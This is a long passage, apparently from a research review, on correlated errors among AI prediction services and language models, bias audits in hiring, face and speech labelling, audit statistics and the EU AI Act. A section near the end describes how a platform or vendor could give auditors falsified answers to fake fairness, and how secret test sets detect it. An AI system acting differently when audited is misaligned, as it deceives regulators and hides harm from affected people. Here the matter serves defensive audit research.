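Using one algorithm everywhere can also hurt the companies that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that take turns hiring from the same pool. Each can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking that both can buy. Under some conditions, each firm, whatever the other does, does better by buying the shared ranking, yet the two would hire better people on average if both used their own. When both use the shared ranking, the second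 firm takes the next name on the list. With its own ranking, it might spot a candidate whom the shared ranking had underrated.

### Jobs are scarce, but correct labels are not

The main reply to Creel and Hellman, from Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is that using different algorithms changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose.

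Separate rankings don't necessarily improve anyone's chances either. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is one third in both cases. A candidate who comes second in every firm's ranking can still go unhired if each firm has a different favourite.

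Hedden and Raghavan accept that different algorithms would help if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold. A rejected candidate would then have a real second chance at the next firm. But they point out that this assumes there are more jobs when the algorithms differ, and they see no reason to expect that.

Their argument is strong for hiring, but it doesn't carry over to most uses of prediction services. Giving one caller a correct transcript, or one shopper a correct gender label, doesn't stop anyone else from getting one. If three speech services fail on different callers, every caller can in principle get a correct transcript. The argument does apply where a label feeds into a decision about something scarce, such as a place on an employer's shortlist, because a better transcript that moves one applicant up the list moves another down.

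Hedden and Raghavan do see an advantage in diversity, because several independent judgments contain more information than one. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality each algorithm could estimate only roughly. Firms with separate algorithms hired better candidates than firms that shared one, but firms that all used the average of the separate estimates did slightly better than both. Hedden and Raghavan note that building such a pooled system may be too expensive in practice. Pooling is easier for a developer who buys labels over the internet, since using three vendors instead of one mainly means paying three fees.

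### Who can turn to another service

People can benefit from disagreement between services only if they notice the error and can reach a service that doesn't make it. Someone dictating a message sees the wrong word and can install another app. A patient can ask for a second opinion, though the skin-lesion data suggest that the second opinion will often repeat the mistake. A shopper whom a camera misclassifies as a man never sees the label and has no way to contest it.

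Job applicants learn that a company has rejected them, but usually not which software it used, and the next company may use the same one. Creel and Hellman report that more than a third of the Fortune 100, the 100 largest US companies by revenue, used the screening firm HireVue. One reason for such concentration, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems.

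Trying again also takes time and money. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds, in a mathematical model of hiring, that applicants who send many applications benefit much more when firms use different algorithms than when they all use the same one. Hedden and Raghavan add that these applicants tend to be wealthier. In the 2023 model, a shared algorithm gives applicants jobs they like better on average, because an applicant whom it rates highly gets offers from every firm and can choose. But it also makes some applicants more likely to get no job, even though their chance of getting their first choice rises too.

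Usually only the developer can switch prediction services, and the developer has little reason to look for people whom every vendor fails. No vendor is responsible for them either, since each sees only its own errors. Moving from Google to Microsoft would have cut a developer's error rate on the spoken digits from 47.2% to 21.7%, but more than half of the remaining errors were on recordings that IBM and Google also got wrong.

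## Whether language models from different providers make the same mistakes

Developers no longer need a separate service for each kind of label. With a written instruction, called a prompt, they can have a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, sort comments, describe photographs or score job applications. Many companies sell such models, but models from different companies often fail on the same inputs and often give the same wrong answer, so someone whom one model misclassifies may fare no better with another. Researchers know much less about which groups these shared failures affect most.

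### Asking for a label in words

A single-task service returns one of its fixed labels. With a general model, the developer chooses the labels and the wording of the request, and the reply can be any text. In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, for the gender of a child in a picture. It replied that the child could be a girl, based on hairstyle and facial features, but that appearance alone does not always settle gender identity. An auditor could count that as "female" or as no answer. Developers usually avoid such ambiguous replies by asking for a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", or a score from 1 to 10.

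A model can also give different answers to the same request, because its word choice is normally partly random. On simple tasks the variation can be small. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested how well models infer gender or race from names. When the researchers repeated the test on 200 names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same label every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 99.5% of them.

Models sometimes refuse to label a person. Leaving out refusals can make a model look more accurate than it is, just as leaving out undetected faces did for Face++ in Gender Shades, so *Who Gets Counted?* reports accuracy both on the labelled names and on all names. Every prompt change that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy on the labelled names.

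### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It uses models' existing answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and one by Stanford, called HELM. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

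| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The HELM questions have four options, so two models that pick wrong answers at random match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes a chance match less likely. This baseline favors the claim of convergence, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo and colleagues show how much such conclusions depend on the baseline. The measure also doesn't capture how often two models are wrong together, and on a task with two labels it would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong label to pick.

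Some pairs of models make nearly the same mistakes. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between the two.

Sharing a company or a basic architecture explains part of models' agreement on wrong answers. With other characteristics held constant, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, a shared company raised it by only 2.2 points.

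Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The paper's regression predicts that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer on 52% of the questions they both miss if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One explanation is that companies are converging on similar training data and methods. Another is that accurate models miss few easy questions, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong.

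### Sixty résumés and twenty models

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then simulated firms that all advertise the same job and interview the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 firms each ranked the applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a different one of the 20 models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none, because all the firms would pick the same people. Restricting the firms to one company's models, or to each company's latest model, excluded only slightly more applicants than choosing models at random.

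These exclusions are not all mistakes, since twenty perfect judges would also all turn away the same 75%. To look for errors, the researchers scored 450 of the résumé and job pairs by hand and subtracted their scores from the models'. The differences were strongly correlated between models, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. But an unusual human score shifts every model's difference in the same direction, so some of this correlation may come from the human scores.

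The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. With 60 applicants and 30 firms, half the applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use, as Hedden and Raghavan's argument about scarce jobs implies. The simulation also matched several predictions of *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, and sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

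The firms did best when they used the latest models. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, but for the firms, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Why correlated forecasts are weaker evidence

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) seems to show even closer agreement. Spiro put 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with outcomes already decided, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of the other two pairs 0.74 and 0.75. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

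Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster. However, the outcome is part of every model's error, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error and the forecast contributes 0.04, so the correlation is

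0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

The real models did better than these two forecasters and may well share biases. For example, all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. But a correlation near 0.8 does not by itself show that the models share biases.

Forecasts are also a poor guide to how models classify people. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, including the best informed, whereas a photograph or recording usually contains enough information for a human to label it correctly. And the forecasting questions concern subjects such as geopolitics and technology, so the errors can't be compared across groups of people.

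### Results by group, one model at a time

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Spiro reports results by demographic group. Most studies that do report them measure the gap between groups separately for each model and don't count the people for whom several models are wrong.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from eight providers on 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than to those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women. Recent models from different companies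 therefore tend to lean the same way, although the evidence for a reversal since 2023 rests on a single older model.

The effects on individuals are larger than these small averages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. The applicant with the Black name got the interview in about 2,180 of these pairs, and the applicant with the white name in about 1,460. Gao and colleagues do not report whether other models changed their answers on the same pairs.

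Results on real job applications were less favourable. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine general models on about 10,000 applications. Names were removed, and applicants had declared their own race and gender. For each model, the researchers divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Across racial groups, eight models had ratios from 0.64 to 0.79, and the ninth reached 0.81. Across combinations of race and gender, all nine fell below 0.8.

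The paper also gives each group's selection rate for two of the models, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Both selected Asian applicants most often and Native American applicants least often, but Hispanic applicants had the second-highest rate with GPT-4o and the second-lowest with Llama. These rates do not measure errors, since the groups may have differed in their qualifications or the jobs they applied for. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model performed best in the comparison.

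Tests with images also find both shared and separate weaknesses. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), eight models judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and on one set of photographs all eight performed worst for the African group. Each model may still have made its errors on different people within that group.

### Rejected by nine models out of ten

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closest to measuring joint failure by group. They tested ten models from ten providers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. They gave each model a job advertisement with two short applicant profiles and asked it to choose one applicant to interview. They made eight versions of one applicant, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman and graduation dates that implied an age under 35 or over 45. They repeated every choice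 20 times and swapped the order of the applicants halfway, because order can affect the answer.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. This happened to 17.3% of applicants. If each model had favoured one of the two applicants at random, it would have happened to about 1%.

| Applicants | Excluded by at least nine models |
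| --- | --- |
| All | 17.3% |
| Younger | 14.5% |
| Older | 20.1% |
| Least excluded of the eight groups | 12.2% |
| Most excluded of the eight groups | 21.7% |

Much of the overall figure probably reflects agreement about who was better qualified. But qualifications cannot explain the gap between older and younger applicants, because each group contained the same 760 profiles with only the name and graduation date changed. This gap is good evidence that models from different providers can share a bias that shuts out more people from one group.

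The researchers also tested each model as it was before the training that teaches it to follow instructions. These versions excluded only 5.6% of applicants, with group rates from 2.9% to 8.3%. The later training widened the gap between the most and least excluded groups from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Bone and colleagues conclude that this training makes inequality worse, which is true of the gap but not of the ratio.

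The test is a limited guide to commercial hiring because the models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the profiles were much shorter than real résumés. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants, but with older technology. It found that, among people who applied to ten positions, one vendor's game-based screening algorithms rejected 4% from all ten.

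### What changing provider can still fix

With e for the old model's error rate and b, as before, for the share of inputs that both models get wrong, the share of the old model's errors that a change of provider corrects is

1 − b/e

Kim and colleagues don't report b directly, but their HELM regressions allow a rough estimate of it for two equally accurate models from different companies. The first row is for models one standard deviation below average accuracy, and the last row is for models one standard deviation above it.

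| Accuracy of the two models | Error rate of each | Both wrong | Errors a switch corrects | If errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below average | 40% | 25% | 38% | 60% |
| Average | 29% | 16% | 43% | 71% |
| Above average | 15% | 9% | 39% | 85% |

Better models fail together on fewer questions, so models' errors can become more alike without more people being misclassified by every model. But switching providers corrects only about four in ten of a good model's errors, and it introduces as many new errors as it corrects. If errors on people overlap as much as errors on exam questions, most people whom a good model misclassifies would still be misclassified after switching providers.

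Developers can look for models that differ more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 newer models from 20 providers. It measured how well their answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, which indicates how similarly the models construct text. Groups of five dissimilar models gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The number of questions all five got wrong was only 0.39 per 100 lower. The paper did not examine demographic groups either.

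On some tasks, one provider is still far ahead. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested how well four models estimate skin tone on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, counting an answer as correct if it was within one type of the true one. On people with type V skin, Gemini was right 95.8% of the time and the other three models 0%, 5% and 36.7%. Those three must therefore have failed together on at least 58% of these people, and all four on at most 4.2%. A developer using one of the three could correct nearly all its errors on this group by switching to Gemini, but would gain little by switching to the model that scored 5%.

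## What the cases show together and what they require of an audit

The table compares nine audits that sent the same inputs to several vendors and broke the results down by group.

| Audit | Services | People or inputs | Groups | Tested | Same worst-served group at every vendor? | Detail in the published results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender Shades | 3 | 1,270 portraits | Sex and skin type | 2017 | Yes, women with darker skin | Group totals |
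| Actionable Auditing | 5 | The same portraits | Sex and skin type | 2018 | Yes, women with darker skin | Group totals |
| DeVries and colleagues | 5, plus a research model | 20,455 photographs | Household income | 2019 | Yes, the poorest homes | Averages and a few examples |
| Koenecke and colleagues | 5 | 115 speakers | Race | 2019 | Yes, Black speakers | Group averages |
| HAPI | 3 for each task | 21 datasets | Sex, race or accent, in four datasets | 2020 to 2022 | Only the size of the gaps | Every answer |
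| Scott and colleagues | 4 | 16 speakers | Four ethnic groups | 2022 | No | Group averages |
| Lost in Moderation | 5 | Four sets of texts | Eight groups the texts are about | 2024 | No | Group scores |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15 models, 4 developers | 78 speakers | Primary language | Published 2026 | Yes, people with a primary language other than English | Group averages |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | 2 | 24 artificial voices | Four accents | Published 2026 | Yes, Mandarin accent | Group averages |

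Eight of the nine cases show which group each vendor served worst, and in six of those eight it was the same group for every vendor. Some of this agreement could be luck. The 2019 speech audit compared two groups across five vendors. If chance decided each vendor's worst-served group, all five would agree 1 time in 16. In the 2018 face audit, which compared four groups, five vendors would agree by chance only 1 time in 256. Luck is a poor explanation for the face results, but all five vendors labelled the same portraits, so their results are not independent evidence.

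In text moderation, by contrast, each of the five services had a different worst-served group. On the ToxiGen sentences, they were worst at separating hateful from harmless texts about these groups: Black people at Amazon, disabled people at Google, LGBTQIA+ people at Microsoft, women at OpenAI and Latino people at Perspective. But at Amazon and Perspective, LGBTQIA+ people were second worst by only one point. If those two differences are noise, LGBTQIA+ people are the worst-served group at three of the five services.

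Even when the same group does worst everywhere, the choice of vendor can matter a great deal. Women with darker skin had the highest error rate at all five face services in 2018, but Microsoft mislabelled 1.5% of them and Amazon 31.4%.

### Six steps

Each of these steps guards against a mistake that one of the cases made or brought to light.

1. Decide what counts as a right answer, which groups to compare and how to match the vendors' labels before sending anything. In HAPI, this matching could decide whether an answer was right. Where most labels are true, as with the portraits of Congress, auditors also need to compare how often each group gets a label.
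2. Send the same inputs to several vendors and name them. An audit of IBM alone in 2017 would have found that it mislabelled 12.0% of men with darker skin, but not that Face++ mislabelled only 0.7% of those it labelled.
3. Record the date, and repeat the test on the same inputs. IBM got 1.7% of one set of spoken digits wrong in 2020, 8.8% in 2021 and 1.5% in 2022.
4. Count missing answers for each group, separately from wrong ones. With undetected faces included, Face++ failed on 8.6% of men with darker skin. The same goes for labels that a confidence threshold discards and for language models that refuse to answer.
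5. Publish each vendor's answer to each input, or at least enough to show which errors the vendors share.
6. Report, for each group, how often the vendors disagree and how often all of them fail. Averages over several vendors, like those in the 2019 speech audit, can't show this.

Repeating the full test every month would be expensive. An auditor could instead send the same 100 inputs every week and rerun the full test only after a label changes. If an update changes 5% of a service's labels, the chance that at least one of the 100 inputs gets a new label is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This works for services that give identical requests the same label, as the image-labelling services in Cummaudo and colleagues' study nearly always did between updates. A language model may change its answer without any update, so the auditor would first have to measure how much its answers normally vary.

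### How certain an error rate is

Microsoft mislabelled 56 of about 270 women with darker skin in Gender Shades, or 20.8%. Another 270 women would have given a somewhat different figure. For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an observed error rate of 20.8% in a sample of 270, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 / 270), or 4.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true error rate between 16.0% and 25.6%.

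The formula breaks down when a service makes no errors. Microsoft mislabelled none of the 385 men with lighter skin, and the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the service could never be wrong about such a man. A better approach is to ask how high the true error rate could be before a perfect result became surprising. With a true rate of p, the chance of no errors among 385 men is (1 − p)³⁸⁵. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.8%, so a true rate of up to 0.8% is still plausible. (Dividing 3 by the number of people gives almost the same answer.)

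Microsoft's error gap is still about 15 points even with the lowest plausible error rate for the women and the highest for the men. The results for smaller groups are less certain. None of the three services made an error on the 27 South African women with lighter skin, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 10.5%.

An audit needs about 1,540 people in each group to measure an error rate of 20% to within 2 percentage points. Halving any margin of error takes four times as many people.

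Several inputs from one person add less information than the same number from different people, because someone whom a service misunderstands once is likely to be misunderstood again. If each person supplies m inputs, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same person's inputs, then n inputs are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take four speakers who each say 1,000 words, with a correlation of just 0.05. Their 4,000 words carry as much information as 79 words from 79 people. At an error rate of 20%, the margin is then about 9 points instead of the 1.2 that the plain formula gives. Most of the differences between groups in Scott and colleagues' audit are too small to rely on for this reason.

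All of these margins of error cover only random sampling error. Members of parliament are not a random sample of the world's women and men, and no formula corrects for the error this introduces.

### Switching from IBM to Microsoft

Suppose a developer in 2017 was considering switching from IBM's gender labels to Microsoft's. Of the 271 women with darker skin, IBM mislabelled 94 and Microsoft 56. Switching would have meant 38 fewer errors, but how many women would have gained or lost depends on how far the two services' errors overlapped, which can't be determined from the published totals.

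| | All of Microsoft's errors are also IBM's | Unrelated errors | No errors in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both services wrong | 56 | about 19 | 0 |
| Only IBM wrong (woman gains) | 38 | about 75 | 94 |
| Only Microsoft wrong (woman loses) | 0 | about 37 | 56 |
| McNemar's statistic | 38 | 13 | 9.6 |

In the first column, the switch helps 38 women and harms nobody. In the last, it helps 94, but 56 women whom the old service labelled correctly now get a wrong label. The difference may not matter much for a new product, since no customer has received a correct label yet, but in a product already in use, the developer would be correcting some customers' labels while making other customers' labels wrong.

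The last row comes from McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same people. Women whom both services get right, or both get wrong, do not help to tell the services apart, so the test ignores them. If the services were equally good, each of the remaining women would be like a coin toss, as likely to be IBM's error as Microsoft's. With g women who gain from the switch and l who lose,

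McNemar's statistic = (g − l)² / (g + l)

If the services were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The two extreme cases give 38² / 38 = 38 and 38² / 150 = 9.6, so Microsoft was better for these women however the errors overlapped.

When two services have similar error rates, the result can depend on how many errors they share. Of the 296 women with lighter skin, Face++ mislabelled 29 and IBM 21. If Face++ also made all of IBM's errors, the statistic is 8² / 8 = 8, which is good evidence that IBM was better. If they shared no errors, it is 8² / 50 = 1.3, which is little evidence. Gender Shades therefore doesn't show whether a developer whose users were mostly lighter-skinned women had reason to prefer IBM to Face++.

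Comparing the two error rates as if they came from different groups of women does not solve this, because the calculation assumes that the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. For IBM and Microsoft, it gives about 13, the same as in the column for unrelated errors.

### What to publish for each group

McNemar's test can be run without a public file of everyone's results. With two labels, g + l is the number of people on whom the two services disagree, so one disagreement count for each group and pair of services would be enough. With more than two labels, the test requires the number of people on whom exactly one of the two services is right.

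Three services can be right or wrong about a person in eight combinations, so for four groups, 32 counts would let a reader work out every error rate, disagreement and joint failure without any information about individuals. But nobody can regroup the counts, so a reader who wants to know about older women, or women with short hair, needs the services' answers for each person, with a code number in place of each portrait.

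Auditors who report joint failures also need to calculate the independence baseline separately for each group. In Gender Shades, the three services had overall error rates of 12.1%, 10.0% and 6.3%. If errors were independent at these rates, all three services would fail together on about one of the 1,270 people. But for women with darker skin the rates were 34.7%, 34.5% and 20.8%, so independent errors would produce about seven joint failures among these women alone. Seven is therefore what one would expect from three services that are each worse at the same group but whose errors are otherwise unrelated. An auditor who compared those seven with the overall baseline would wrongly conclude that the services shared mistakes to a striking degree.

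### One service in many products

An audit of a service cannot show whether the products built on it are fair. Lewicki and colleagues argue that fairness depends on the setting, but vendors sell the same service to every customer. Some harms appear only when a customer uses the service in a particular way, or among people with particular customs and expectations. A vendor cannot foresee all these uses, and Lewicki and colleagues consider it infeasible to make a service that is fair in all of them.

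The 2019 speech audit shows that the same speech recognition can produce a much larger racial disparity in one product than in another. When dictating a message, Black speakers would have to correct nearly twice as many words as white speakers. Based on the services' average results, an interview program that discarded any recording whose transcript was more than half wrong would discard Black speakers' recordings about 14 times as often as white speakers'.

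A developer therefore has to test the finished product too, with the product's own inputs and thresholds, and count the decisions that result from the labels, as well as the labels themselves. A public audit can still save work by ruling out vendors that do badly on the people the product is for.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

Vendors could also cheat in an audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that gives a regulator different answers from those it gives users. They say that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance, which gives a platform time to prepare. They also mention a study of Facebook's recommendations that was criticized because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the research. That difference alone doesn't show that Facebook intended to deceive.

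In their model, the regulator checks demographic parity by measuring the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable answer. Parity is easy to fake because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. Suppose a service approves 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. It can close the gap by changing 20 of the women's refusals to approvals in its replies to the regulator, while still giving its customers the old answers.

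To catch a platform that gives dishonest answers, the regulator needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. It then accepts only a set of answers that is both fair and believable. But a platform that knows what the regulator will believe can provably pass every time by choosing answers that meet both conditions. Public test data therefore offer no protection against a platform willing to cheat.

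Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the regulator collect inputs with known correct answers and keep those answers private. The regulator treats the platform as honest only if its error rate on this dataset is below a limit, τ. The platform doesn't know the dataset, so it is safest changing as few answers as possible. In the example, it has to change 20 of 200. If 10 of the 200 were already wrong, and the platform picks the 20 without knowing which answers are wrong, it will make about 19 right answers wrong and correct about one error. Its error rate will rise from 5% to about 14%, which the regulator would catch with a limit of 10% but not with a limit of 20%.

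How well the defence works depends on δ, the distance between the regulator's correct answers and the nearest set of answers that satisfies parity. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of detection assuming that every model within the limit is equally likely. The chance is zero when δ is zero, because the correct answers are then already equal between the groups, and a platform that evens out its answers moves no further from them. It approaches certainty as δ approaches τ. They also assume that an honest service always stays within the limit, but in practice a regulator that sets a strict limit might accuse a vendor whose service is honest but inaccurate.

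Most of the audits in the table are harder to fool than this regulator, because they compare the services' answers with known right answers. To hide its errors, a vendor would have to recognise the auditor and supply the right answers, for instance by storing those of a public test set or paying people to label the auditor's photographs. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues deliberately study the worst case, in which the platform receives all the questions at once and knows that they come from an audit. An auditor with an ordinary customer account can spread the requests over weeks. It can also check directly for special treatment by sending the same inputs from a second account under another name. If the service normally gives identical requests the same label, frequent differences between the two accounts would be hard to explain without special treatment, unless an update had reached only one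 of them.

The need to keep the test set secret conflicts with the need to publish it. One compromise is to split the set, publish one half with every vendor's answers, and keep the other half for the next round. If a vendor's error rate then falls much further on the published half than on the unpublished half, the vendor has probably tuned its service to the published inputs. The unpublished half doesn't stay secret for ever, because the vendor sees the inputs whenever the auditor sends them, though not the correct answers.

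### Who must test under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will make some of this testing compulsory through its rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover certain biometric and hiring uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these rules, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date. As of December 2026, therefore, these rules do not yet require vendors or their customers to test such systems for bias.

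When the duty begins, it will fall on the "provider". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* describes this as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company or authority that only uses the system is a "deployer".

Providers will have three relevant duties:

- They must test the system before selling it or putting it into service, against measures and thresholds set in advance, under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*.
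- They must examine their training and test data for possible biases, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, under the European Commission's *Article 10*.
- Their instructions must state the system's tested accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups, under the European Commission's *Article 13*.

Deployers have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious problems. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and representative. They must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. But the article does not require them to measure error rates by group. The 2026 amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data,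 such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but states that they have no obligation to look for bias.

If a firm sells software for scoring recorded job interviews and buys its transcripts from a cloud vendor, the firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it must do the testing. The employer that uses the software is the deployer. The cloud vendor is a supplier, and must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the interview firm. When the Act was still a proposal, Lewicki and colleagues pointed out that the legal provider could be the customer of an AI service, and that such customers may lack the skills and access to find faults in a model they do not control.

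The amended Act partly answers this objection. If a company turns someone else's general system into a high-risk one, the company becomes the provider. An employer that instructs a general language model to rank applicants would probably be in this position. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor may therefore be able to avoid much of this work by adding that restriction to its terms of use. Suppliers of paid services also have a separate duty to make a written agreement, and this duty has no such exception.

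### Which uses count as high-risk

The most heavily audited task in this field, labelling faces as male or female, will mostly fall outside these rules. In the European Commission's *Biometrics* page of examples, a system that infers customers' gender to personalise advertising is not high-risk, because EU data protection law doesn't list gender among the especially sensitive kinds of data. By the same reasoning, the high-risk rules would not require anyone to test cameras that count men and women in a shopping centre. They would require testing if the same cameras were used to infer shoppers' emotions, though detecting a smile does not count as inferring emotion.

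The hiring examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page include software that ranks CVs and software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers. The examples follow draft guidelines that the Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), so some of the boundaries may change.

| Use | High-risk, by the Commission's examples? | Who must test from 2 December 2027 | Can the Act require an outside assessor? |
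| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferring customers' gender for advertising | No | Nobody under these rules | No |
| Unlocking a phone with a face | No | Nobody under these rules | No |
| Identifying a suspect from security cameras | Yes, where the law permits it | Provider | Yes |
| Recognising callers' emotions from their voices | Yes, where the law permits it | Provider | Yes |
| Ranking CVs or scoring interview answers | Yes | Provider | No |

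Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems check their own compliance through internal control. Among the uses in the table, only the biometric ones can require a check by an independent body, as the last column reflects. An employer will thus usually depend on the seller's own tests, much as customers of prediction services do today.

Many existing systems will also be exempt, because the rules apply to a system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how the rule on design changes will work for prediction services, since vendors often replace the model without telling customers, and a provider may not know that a component of its product has changed.

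None of the testing duties described here requires a provider to compare its system with competitors' systems or to find out whether they fail the same people. Each provider could pass its own test while the same applicants did badly with every system. Only someone with access to several systems could discover this, and the Act gives outside researchers little help. *Whose Risks Count?* points out that providers must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public.

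In the United States, securities rules already require listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, including risks from AI. These rules do not require a test for bias, and the resulting filings are a poor source of information about it. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.
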